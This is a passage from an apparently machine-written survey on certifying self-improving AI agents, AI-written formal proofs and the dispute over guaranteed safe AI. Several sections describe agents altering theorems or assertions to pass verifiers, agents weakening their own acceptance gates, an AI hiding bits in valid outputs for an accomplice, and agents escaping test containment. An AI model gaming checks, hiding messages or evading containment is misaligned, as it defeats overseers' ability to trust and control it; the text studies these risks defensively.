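| 1 | 0.025 | 18,000 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 38,000 | 154,000 |
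| 100 | 0.000005 | 61,000 | 244,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 84,000 | 336,000 |

The growth is only logarithmic, but the totals are large. Even for single scores, the first 100 attempts need a total of about 5.2 million samples. If each sample is a coding task that takes a minute, that is almost ten years of computing time. A benchmark with 300 tasks would measure a score only to within about 9 percentage points at an error probability of 0.01.

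These figures are also too low for a system to recognise good updates reliably. If the true gain is exactly 0.01, the measured gain will fall short of 0.01 about half the time. To have a 90% chance of accepting such an update at attempt 100, the same kind of test needs about 500,000 paired samples.

A better test can need far fewer examples. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, but two versions of a model usually agree on most examples. Suppose only the new version is right on 3% of examples, and only the old version is right on 2%. A test that uses only these disagreements needs roughly 16,000 examples to do the same job, by the usual normal approximation.

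### The experiments

Wu and colleagues first tested their rule on a program that estimates integrals. The program can divide the range of integration into 8 to 64 intervals, and each change to the program alters that number. Its utility is the share of 36 integrals that it estimates to within 0.001. Since they could calculate every utility exactly, they knew which changes were real improvements. They ran each acceptance rule 2,000 times, with 40 proposals per run.

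| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after a quick test on 8 examples | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirm each change at 5% error | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirm within a budget for the run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirming changes clearly prevented bad ones, but most of the benefit came from having any confirmation step. The budget did not affect the errors and used slightly more resources. Under a stricter accuracy requirement, even the quick test produced no errors and matched the budget's success rate.

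The budget did reduce errors in a second set of simulations, where some changes helped, some did nothing and some did harm. With the budget, at most 0.2% of runs had a false acceptance, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% when each test had its own 5% error allowance. But nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect. Even without the budget, harmful changes were accepted in at most one run in 2,000. When the available improvements were small, the budget cut the number of useful changes accepted per run from 1.30 to 0.32 and reduced the final utility by about three quarters. The budget is therefore a poor choice if accepting a useless change does little harm.

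The third experiment applied the rule to weight updates. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, continued training three copies of it at different learning rates, and picked the copy that did best on development images. They then compared this copy with its parent on 25,000 fresh draws from a separate pool. The copy was right and the parent wrong on 3,941 draws, and the reverse was true on 954, so the system installed the copy. On another held-out set, the copy's accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 65.4% for the parent.

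In the second round, the best copy was 0.43 percentage points better than its parent on the development images. On the 25,000 draws, it did better than its parent 401 times and worse 405 times, and the system rejected it. The apparent gain may have come from picking the best of three copies, an error that a fresh test is meant to catch.

Two attempts show that the procedure can be carried out, but they don't measure how often it fails over a long run. Wu and colleagues reported longer training runs in an earlier version of their paper, but they now class those runs as exploratory because the recorded bounds don't support some of the acceptances.

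A lasting budget can also stop improvement. At attempt 10 in the simulations, the test could draw at most 512 samples and had a 4.6% chance of accepting a change that raised utility by 0.10. No test with the same limits could have had more than a 14.6% chance of accepting it. Wu and colleagues prove that under such a cap on samples, a system that runs forever will almost surely accept only finitely many changes.

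### Rare failures and new situations

The certificate covers only the average score, so a certified update can still be dangerous. Suppose a new version of an agent solves 1 percentage point more of its tasks but deletes the user's files once in every 10,000 tasks. If the score counts a deletion as one more failed task, the average still rises by 0.99 percentage points.

A separate test could look for deletions, but it would need far more samples. To show that deletions happen less than once in a million tasks, at the error probability allowed for attempt 100, the system would have to observe about 12 million tasks without one. Even that wouldn't detect a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the test data.

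The certificate also applies only to one distribution of examples. Training the toy network on x = 0.5 improved its score there but made it break its limit at x = 1, which a test at x = 0.5 would have missed. Emergent misalignment is the same problem in a language model, since a certificate based on coding tasks would have missed the change in GPT-4o's other answers.

An improving agent makes this harder, because people are likely to give it new kinds of work. Wu and colleagues accept that a change in distribution needs a new statistical argument. Dividing the run into periods, each with its own budget, doesn't provide that argument.

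### When self-modification removes the guarantee

Collecting fresh test data for every change is expensive, so it would help if an agent could reuse the same data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when this is safe. They use VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. A family's VC dimension is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way.

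One of their examples is an agent that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial. Suppose the agent has 100 training examples and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this improves the fit. Polynomials of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1, so at degree 99 the agent can reproduce any set of labels for its examples, including random ones. A perfect fit is then no longer evidence that the agent has learned anything, even though each increase in degree looked like an improvement when the agent made it.

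Their main theorem concerns the set of all classifiers the agent could reach by modifying itself. If this set has a finite VC dimension, a large enough sample guarantees that the agent can learn to do nearly as well as the best classifier in it, whatever the distribution. If the dimension is infinite, no sample size guarantees this for every distribution.

The limit on VC dimension has to apply to all the families of classifiers the agent can move between, taken together. A family that contains a single classifier has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can move between infinitely many such families may be able to reach every classifier.

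Ordinary weight updates don't cross this boundary, because a fixed architecture already includes every setting of its weights. Changes that add new possibilities, such as larger networks, more memory or new tools, can cross it. An agent that loses the guarantee may still do well. Wang and colleagues note that large networks often generalise much better than worst-case theory predicts.

One proposed rule, called Two-Gate, accepts a change to the agent's classifier only if it passes two gates. The first gate requires the new classifier's error on the validation data to be at least 2ε + τ lower than the current one's, where ε is the most that either measured error could differ from the true error. Each accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least τ, so with τ = 0.01 and a starting error of 30%, the agent can make at most 30 accepted changes. The second gate requires the new classifier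 to belong to a family of limited VC dimension, which the designer fixed before looking at the validation data.

The second gate limits the flexibility of the classifier family, which lets the agent reuse the same validation data. The measurements are accurate for every classifier in the family at once, so they hold for whichever one the agent picks. The Statistical Gödel Machine needs no limit on flexibility, but it must draw fresh data for every attempt.

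The second gate looks impractical for a modern network. With a VC dimension of a billion and an ε of 0.01, it would require about ten trillion validation examples, ignoring constant factors. Wang and colleagues also assume that all the data come from one unchanging distribution.

The rule also needs protection from the agent, because an agent that gains by accepting more changes has a reason to weaken the gates if it can edit them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or guarding them with another gate, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the last gate.

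### Frozen weights and a changing scaffold

Rules about self-improvement often cover only whether a developer has retrained the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argued in September 2026 that this is not enough, because an agent can also improve by rewriting its scaffold.

If an agent's work has a quality of 0.6 and can't go above 1, its future gains can total at most 0.4. It could make 40 gains of 0.01 but not 41, so gains must eventually shrink towards zero. If a new tool lets the agent do better work, the limit rises and the gains can continue. For instance, the agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check patches it couldn't check before.

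The paper adds two assumptions about a model with frozen weights W: rewriting the scaffold can widen the set of changes the agent can reach, and W sets a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. If both hold, freezing the weights guarantees that a ceiling exists, but not that behaviour stays steady below it. The algebra was checked in Lean, which refuted one of the paper's conjectures about combining agents. The Lean proof does not cover the two assumptions.

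I doubt the second assumption holds for an agent with broad access. A scaffold that can run arbitrary programs could call a stronger model or train a new one, and the original weights would then put no useful limit on the whole system.

The data fit a ceiling but don't establish one. On 55 SWE-bench tasks, the stronger of two models gained 0.156 on average in the first round of revision, then 0.068 and 0.029 in the next two. But each round also left fewer and harder tasks to solve. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, the amount of code changed tended to fall from one commit to the next, but it fell similarly in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools.

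The argument also matters for formal proofs, because the wrapper statement allows the weights to change but not the wrapper. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead keeps its weights fixed and rewrites the code around them. A guarantee about that code holds only if the agent can't change the code, or if a fixed checker requires a new proof after every change. The checker must also keep the policy fixed, or the agent could prove its new code correct against a weaker policy. Checking may be fast, since Dafny took only seconds on Moon and Varshney's proofs.

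Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to find out how much scaffolds matter. It would keep one model frozen and give it four scaffolds in turn:

1. No tools.
2. The ability to run tests.
3. The ability to search the code as well.
4. The ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues specified, but did not run, an experiment on four scaffolds. Every scaffold would get the same tasks and the same number of rounds, and the agent would continue even after a success. The researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If that share stayed the same on all four scaffolds, they would not be extending what the agent can do, and auditing the weights alone would be enough for them. If the share rose, scaffold changes would need audits too.

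## Audits of verified software, and proofs written by AI

Requiring a new proof for every change to an agent's code makes sense only if proved code fails less often than other code and writing the proofs is practical. Researchers have tested the first condition by looking for bugs in verified software. Writing the proofs became much easier in 2026, because AI agents can now write long machine-checked proofs of code by themselves.

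### Bugs in verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay in agreement even when messages arrive late or get lost. The protocols for this are easy to get wrong, which makes them good candidates for proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three implementations with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Many were serious, and some crashed servers or made them return incorrect results.

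The bugs were in the specifications, in the auxiliary tools, and in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a proved program to the operating system. A specification can require too little. The lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* raise the question of whether each request takes effect at most once. Suppose a client asks a server to move £100, the reply gets lost, and the client asks again. If the specification doesn't mention repeated requests, a server that moves £200 may still meet it. The shim layer can violate the proof's assumptions. If the proof assumes that every message arrives whole but the shim cuts off long ones, the proved code receives inputs that the proof doesn't cover.

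Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols and found none, whereas their analysis of known bugs in unverified distributed systems did find protocol bugs. The proofs seem to have removed the kind of error they covered.

Jones (2017) objected to that comparison in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He argued that the fair question is which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. A system whose developers spent years on a proof may have fewer bugs partly because of the time they spent.

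CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. In "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested it alongside ordinary compilers such as GCC and LLVM. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. Any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers.

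CompCert had bugs too, but in the parts without a proof. Early versions produced wrong code because of errors in the front end, which was then unverified. Another fault came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on an offset in one instruction, so CompCert generated offsets that didn't fit. Testing found no wrong-code errors in the proved middle of the compiler in about six years of processor time, but kept finding them in the optimisers of the other compilers. GCC and LLVM had far more developers and users than CompCert, so greater effort on CompCert alone can't easily explain the difference.

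### Assumptions and costs

These bugs were in the kinds of places that seL4's developers list as assumptions: assembly and boot code, the hardware model, and devices outside the proof. An equally important assumption for an AI agent, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, is that all its effects pass through the intended boundary. In 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI reached the systems of outside organisations during security tests that should have contained them, according to Anadolu Agency's July report "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" and OpenAI's August "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report". These incidents are evidence about effect exclusivity, not about verified code.

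seL4 also shows what a proof used to cost. Gerwin Klein and colleagues gave the figures in "seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" (2009). The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including 9 for tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The work on the C code exposed 144 bugs that earlier testing and use had missed. Few projects could pay nine times the cost of their software to find such bugs.

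### Agents that write proofs

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, used a general coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, to write proofs. Their main test was Iris, a library for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) for proving properties of concurrent programs that share memory. Proving a single Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days.

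For each lemma, they deleted the human proof and kept the statement. The agent wrote a new proof using any approach, and Aria, the program surrounding the agent, ran the proof checker. If the proof failed, Aria returned the failing line, the error message and the goal still to be proved. The agent could retry up to 30 times.

| Library | Lemmas | Proved | On the first attempt | Most retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
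| Iris core | 4,257 | All | 79% | 28 |
| RustBelt (parts of Rust's standard library) | 217 | All | 73% | 13 |
| reglang (regular languages) | 318 | All | 75.5% | 6 |
| iris-lean (Iris in Lean) | 72 | All | 90% | 1 |

The Iris run took about 380 hours of model time, or 321 seconds per lemma. Even at one hour per lemma, an expert would need more than two years of full-time work. Earlier systems for Coq had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they tried, mostly on easier material.

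The human proofs of the Coq lemmas are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues blocked its access to the internet and to old versions of the files, and report that its proofs differ from the human ones except for trivial lemmas. There were no Lean proofs of the Lean lemmas for the model to memorize, although Coq versions of the same three files exist.

A second advantage, which is harder to remove, is that experts had already chosen the definitions and divided the theory into 4,257 provable steps. The size of those steps matters. The Lean files state the same mathematics in 72 lemmas instead of 49, and the agent proved 90% of the smaller lemmas on the first attempt, compared with 75.5% of the larger ones, though the total time was about two hours in both cases.

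The results are weaker when fewer of these steps exist. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested *ProsaBuddy* on 24 lemmas from publications on real-time scheduling, which concerns whether a computer can finish its tasks by their deadlines. None was in the existing Rocq library. Using GPT-5.4, with the human-written proofs as hints, ProsaBuddy proved 17 of them. The successful proofs used between 0.3 and 49 million tokens each, with a median of about 13 million. A general coding agent with the same model and hints proved only 3.

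### Writing the specification

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, used the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified to test whether an agent can also write the statement to be proved. One issue reports that the plotting library Matplotlib cuts off part of a histogram because it computes the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each of its sides. Without the second condition, a box that is too large would also pass.

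The table gives the share of issues that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved, as measured by hidden tests. The ranges cover three different verifiers.

| What the agent received | Resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| Also a verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue, the code and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

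The agent did not clearly benefit from writing and proving its own specification, but giving it a correct one removed about two thirds of its failures. Less than half of that gain came from learning which functions to change. The agent that wrote the correct specifications when the benchmark was built could see the accepted fix and the hidden tests, so the experiment does not show how to get a good specification before the bug is fixed.

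In a separate test, language-model auditors accepted only 56% of the agent's specifications. The most common fault was covering only part of the required behaviour. If a fix needs changes in two functions and the specification mentions only one, the agent can prove its patch correct while leaving the other function broken. The PocketFlow specification that was true of an empty list was an extreme case of this fault.

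Tests also have gaps. The auditors took the unaided agent's patches that had passed the tests and searched for inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the accepted fix. Counting a patch as a failure where they found such an input lowered the agent's score from 85.0% to 58.2%, so about 32% of the passing patches failed the audit. Some of the differences may be harmless, since an issue can allow more than one fix.

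The proofs in this benchmark cover only a model of the new code, written in the verifier's language, and they rely on assumptions about the existing functions it calls. Ma and colleagues use tests and language-model judges to decide whether the Python patch matches that model.

### Agents that change the theorem

For an agent that can edit files, changing a theorem may be easier than proving it. Liu and colleagues warn that the agent might silently alter the statement, weaken a definition or add an unproved axiom. For example, if asked to prove that min(wx, 1) is at most 1 for every weight w, an agent could add the assumption that w is 0, or it could declare the theorem itself as an axiom. The proof checker would accept either file, because it only checks the proof against the statement and axioms it is given.

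In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026) used an AI agent to prepare functions from two C projects, curl and libuv, for a verifier. This let the verifier detect all three historical bugs they had chosen. But agents in these experiments also tried prohibited operations, including changing the developers' assertions, which are the conditions the verifier was supposed to check.

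ProsaBuddy therefore audits every finished proof:

1. Rocq has to accept the whole file.
2. The proof itself may contain only commands that advance the proof or ask about its current state.
3. Everything outside the proof has to match a stored copy of the original file, except for imports from two trusted libraries.

The audit runs in a separate process, so the agent can't influence it by changing the state of its own proof session. The audit program has not been proved correct and is part of the trusted base. Aria similarly rejects placeholders for missing proofs, new axioms and new imports, and confirms that the target lemma is still present and unchanged.

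### A project in which agents wrote everything

A stored copy protects a theorem only if somebody has checked that the theorem is the right one. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which agents wrote all the code, proofs and specifications, and a human reviewed only the specifications. The human had about 5,100 lines to read, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of theory, proof and verified code.

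The agents built checkers for the results of solvers, programs that decide whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. Program verifiers such as Verus, a tool for Rust code, depend on solvers. Verus treats a program as proven correct when the solver finds that no violation is possible, so a solver bug can lead to a false proof.

A certificate makes a solver's answer of "no solution" checkable. Suppose the conditions are "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The first two together require x to be true, and the last two require it to be false, so no solution exists. The certificate lists these steps, and a small checker with a correctness proof confirms each one. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers behind Verus's proofs of 20 Rust packages, including the proofs of the fast versions of the checkers themselves. On one laptop, this took about as long as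 the original verification. The project also found defects that could make three existing proof checkers accept false results and five solvers report them.

Philipp concludes that agents can "just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software". In one case, a program that checks part of Verus's translation reported full success throughout six rounds of review, although four of them found errors in its underlying definitions. One reviewer used such an error to get a false result certified. In another test, a checker deliberately altered to print "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate still passed verification, because the proof covered its decision but not the text it printed.

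The project used several safeguards against this:

- After review, the specifications are frozen, and the agents that write the implementation may not edit them.
- A manifest lists everything that remains trusted, and a tool compares the list with the code.
- A separate agent reruns every check from a clean start.
- Most kinds of certificate have two checkers, which different agents wrote using different proof tools.

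Philipp tested these safeguards by planting defects. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary programs that enforced the rules let defects through in six places. He fixed all six, but those programs still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agents they reviewed, so they could miss the same kinds of errors.

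A frozen specification can still be incomplete. A checker that rejected every certificate would satisfy one of the frozen specifications. Similarly, a policy program that blocks every action can satisfy VeriGuard's constraints.

### Cheaper proofs for code and for weights

An agent can use a proof checker to check each attempt at a proof quickly and reliably, and try again if it fails. This helps most with code, because code often has a short specification, and its functions and loops suggest how to divide the proof into lemmas.

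With the same structure, if an agent edits one function in its scaffold, only the lemmas that depend on that function need new proofs. Proving ten lemmas at the average speed of the Iris run would take just under an hour of model time. Requiring a proof for every scaffold change therefore looks much more practical than one would expect from seL4, which took 20 person-years.

Trained weights have little of this structure, and the hardness theorems apply to AI provers as to any other algorithm. When a property has a formula, as local robustness does, verifiers already do the calculation without an expert. A weight update can also change every weight in the network at once, so there may be no unchanged part whose lemmas still hold.

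AI can still help indirectly by building better verifiers, as it did with Vibecheck, or perhaps by finding the kind of explanation that Gross and colleagues needed for their compact proofs.

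## The dispute over where to aim formal proofs

AI agents can now prove much more about code than verifiers can prove about trained weights. People who want to use formal proofs to make AI safer disagree about which part of a system the proofs should cover. That choice determines whether a proof still holds after training changes the weights.

| Proposal | What the proof covers | After a weight update |
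|---|---|---|
| Replace the network with code extracted from it | The extracted program | The old program keeps its proof, and a newly extracted one needs its own |
| Check the network's outputs against a model of the world | Each output | The checker still works, and every output needs a proof, as before |
| Verify the infrastructure | Software around the network | Still valid |
| Verify the network | One set of weights, or a certified region | Still valid only inside the region |

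### Code in place of the network

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that engineers design AI systems so that their safety can be proved. An AI would discover a useful algorithm and write it as proof-carrying code, and secure hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They expect that the deployed programs generally won't be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify.

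Networks are good at learning because the gradient shows how to improve every weight a little. That advantage no longer matters once training ends, so Tegmark and Omohundro see no reason to keep running the network after somebody has written its algorithm as ordinary code. An AI could write the code from its own knowledge, as a physicist can write down how objects fall, or a second AI could work out the algorithm from the first one's weights.

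Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest of four numbers, and even these made occasional mistakes. The program max(a, b, c, d) is always right and easy to verify, and no weight update can affect it, which shows the appeal of proving properties of code instead. But the researchers knew the specification before they trained anything, so they had nothing to learn from the network.

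Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro lend his view some support by noting that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. If a network recognises faces by combining thousands of weak cues, the program extracted from it might be little more than a list of the same weights.

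They also concede that an AI may need to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly human ability across most tasks, before it can turn its own knowledge into code. Some researchers think that would be too late. In *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk, Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can have a larger share of their knowledge extracted. He points out that cats can't code, while people can put a modest fraction of what they know into code. The comparison also suggests that most of the knowledge would remain in the network.

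Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI, partly because of Gödel's completeness theorem. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it. This is true in principle, but a proof may be far too long to write down, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system has a flaw.

### What the 96% measures

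The published summary of Tegmark's talk links extraction to "96% verification success requiring only 300 lines of Python". Tegmark doesn't make that connection in the talk. The 300 lines are a proof checker, and the 96% comes from a test in which language models verified existing programs, none of which had been extracted from a network.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) report the test in *A benchmark for vericoding*. Each of the test's 782 Dafny programs came with a specification, and the model had to supply the missing parts of the proof. They also tested vericoding, in which the model receives only a specification and must write both the program and the proof. The last column counts a task as solved if any model solved it.

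| Task | Number of tasks | Best single model | At least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove an existing Dafny program | 782 | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Write and prove a program in Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Write and prove a program in Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Write and prove a program in Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The best result on the first task had been 68% in June 2024, so progress was fast. Most of the vericoding tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

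Later agents have proved much harder material, including the whole Iris core library. This is good evidence that AI will make proofs of code easy to produce, but weak evidence about extraction. Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues worked on extraction in *Opening the AI black box* (2024), which combines program synthesis with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies program synthesis to attention, but this is still a long way from replacing a language model with code.

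### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of approaches that can leave the network in place. In Nora Ammann's summary of the design (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*), a world model predicts the results of each output, a specification defines which results are acceptable, and a verifier checks the output against both before it takes effect.

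The large learned network that proposes the outputs can stay unverified, because the proof is about what an output would do according to the world model and doesn't depend on the network's weights. The world model may contain small neural networks, but Ammann wants people to be able to audit it. Containment verification also leaves the large network unrestricted, but it models only the scaffold, not the outside world.

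Hatfield-Dodds first objects to formal verification because the weights of even a small language model are intractable to reason about. Ammann largely agrees, and so does Omohundro in a comment on her post, at least for transformers. The objection therefore doesn't count against their proposals. Hatfield-Dodds's second objection, that a world model moves the problem without solving it, is harder to answer.

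Ammann replies that the model can be a sound overapproximation rather than an exact description. Such a model allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't. The braking wrapper, for example, failed on the wet road because it assumed stronger brakes than the car had. A more cautious assumption of 3 m/s² of braking would have been sound on both roads, but the wrapper would have required about seven more metres of clear road before letting the network act.

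Seven extra metres is reasonable for a car. For an economy or a human body, the model might have to allow for so many possibilities that the verifier would reject every useful action. One commenter under Ammann's post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. He describes the agenda as vaporware and asks for a demonstration project. Another commenter considers this unfair, because the paper was less than a year old and its supporters hadn't promised major projects so soon.

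The same critic says that monitoring a system at run time would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can detect that the model is wrong and switch to a backup. Ammann's position seems right, although the warning can come too late, as the wet road example showed.

A clever AI might also hide a message in an output that passes the check. If 1,024 programs all meet the specification, the AI can send ten bits of information to an accomplice or a later copy of itself by choosing one of them. Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. She would also accept a looser limit on how much information the choice can carry. A proof of uniqueness is plausible for the lowest-cost delivery route, if there are no ties, but most requests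 for a program or a report have many acceptable answers. A commenter's question about what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify remains open.

### Mathematical proofs and physical outcomes

In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that a proof covers a system of symbols and not the physical world. One passage Ammann quotes is about the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would work as designed, but no proof that the spacecraft would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

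Omohundro replies that engineers can design systems to suit their models. Semiconductor specialists, for example, follow design rules that make a chip's behaviour predictable. Similarly, if an attacker can reach a device only through its digital channels, a proof about the software covers the attack. A proof that covers physical attacks needs a model of the device and of what the attacker can do to it. This is a good argument for restricting the environment where possible, as with a chip, but it helps less in a hospital or on a city street.

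Dickson also objects to promises of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe answers that the specification itself may involve probabilities, so a proof could establish that the chance of harm is below some limit. But the limit holds only if the model is sound. If the proved limit is δ and the chance that the model is unsound is ε, then

chance of harm ≤ δ + ε

If δ is one in a million and ε is one in a hundred, the total is just over 1%, almost all from ε. A better proof would lower only δ. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit. That is an advantage, but readers will probably think "guaranteed" covers ε too.

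The argument over DNA synthesis shows that the difficulty of a proof depends on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI systems for biochemical design would not synthesise anything unless it was "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds says this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed judging automatically which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the approved sequences, and the machine would synthesise only those.

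Ammann suggests something in between. A computer would compare every protein that a virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it enter a cell. She accepts that this would also block some helpful gene therapies.

| Property to prove | What a model has to cover | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence is safe for humans | Every effect on the body | Little, but nobody can build the model |
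| The virus can't enter human cells | Proteins at the cell surface | Harm that doesn't require infection, such as a toxin |
| The machine makes only listed sequences | The machine and its software | Whether the board's list is right |

The objection defeats the 2023 wording but not the approved list, which is feasible because it leaves the biology to the board.

### Verified infrastructure as one layer

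Some specialists in formal methods accept most of these criticisms. They consider proofs about the learned component unworkable, partly because even compact proofs about a toy transformer take a lot of work. They would rather verify the interfaces through which a dangerous AI would act and the software it would have to break through, such as remote-login programs and power grid controls. They accept that bad specifications and timing leaks would remain.

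These specialists therefore see verified software as one layer of protection among several. A commenter on Ammann's post, who works on guaranteed safe AI, compares verified software to a slice of Swiss cheese, whose holes other slices may cover. The commenter adds that if everyone agreed with this view, "guaranteed safe" would be a misnomer.

Hatfield-Dodds supports better software security, but in the comment that appears to be his, he says it is "not really an AI safety agenda". Another commenter replies that a hostile state could steal a laboratory's best model, which would ruin any safety plan that depended on controlling that model. The 2026 incidents, in which agents reached external systems during security tests, strengthen the case for treating secure software as part of AI safety.

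A third objection from Hatfield-Dodds is that an AI built only as a tool won't stay one. Anyone can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and automatically carrying out the answer. Omohundro accepts the danger and warns that small models running on phones may soon be capable enough to cause harm. He concludes that society needs infrastructure that no AI can subvert, no matter who runs the AI.

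The largest test of these ideas, a programme called Safeguarded AI, has moved in the same direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. In its original thesis, published in early 2024, the programme aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers, which check its outputs.

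In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme would no longer fund a team to develop specialised machine learning for this work. Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

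Ammann had taken over as director by May 2026, when the programme published a new thesis. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as the first application. It still intends to work on physical systems as the tools improve, and it runs until the end of 2027. It attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and to politics, so the change isn't evidence that gatekeepers fail technically. But it means convincing demonstrations on complex physical systems are still to come.

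### The case for proofs about weights

The strongest argument for verifying learned components is that the other proposals may depend on it. The braking wrapper takes the distance to the obstacle as an input. If a network estimates that distance from camera images and gets it wrong, the car can crash even though the wrapper's proof is correct. Wrappers also can't enforce local robustness.

Ammann's 2026 thesis gives a similar reason for including neural networks in formal models: some of the systems people want to verify have neural controllers. Ammann accepts that directly proving that such a controller keeps a power grid stable may be intractable, and instead proposes neural certificates, which are learned functions whose existence implies the property. Finding a certificate takes a lot of search, but checking it takes much less computation.

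A Lyapunov function is the classic example. It assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at the target and falls with every step, so the system must approach the target. Suppose a controller with weight w moves an object from position x to position x − wx, and the target is 0. The function V(x) = |x| is a certificate if the new distance, |1 − w| × |x|, is smaller than the old one, which is true for every w between 0 and 2.

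The update from 0.9 to 1.12 that broke the output limit f(x) ≤ 1 would therefore leave this certificate valid. For a complicated system, a second network can learn V, and a verifier checks that V falls everywhere. After the controller's weights change, the old V may still work, so the developer can recheck it before searching for a new one.

The successes with small controllers and certified regions of weight space partly support this approach. Such proofs need a formula for the property and a network small enough for useful bounds. Many controllers and sensors could meet both conditions, but a chatbot meets neither. Omohundro's own example of successful network verification is a textbook on simpler networks.

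### Disagreements of fact and of aim

Some of these disputes will depend on how the technology develops. The evidence increasingly favours those who expect AI to make proofs of software easy to produce. There is much less evidence on whether sound models of complex physical systems can be precise enough to be useful, or whether developers can extract most of a network's abilities as code. A verified controller that performed well on a real power grid would count against Hatfield-Dodds's scepticism about world models, and an extracted program that translated as well as a language model would count against his doubts about explicit code.

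People also disagree about which harms a proof has to rule out. If the main worry is stolen models and hacked infrastructure, proofs about ordinary software address it directly. Preventing a power cut or a collision also requires a model of physical processes. Dickson sets a harder test, which includes chatbots that never misinform and protection against losing control of AI altogether.

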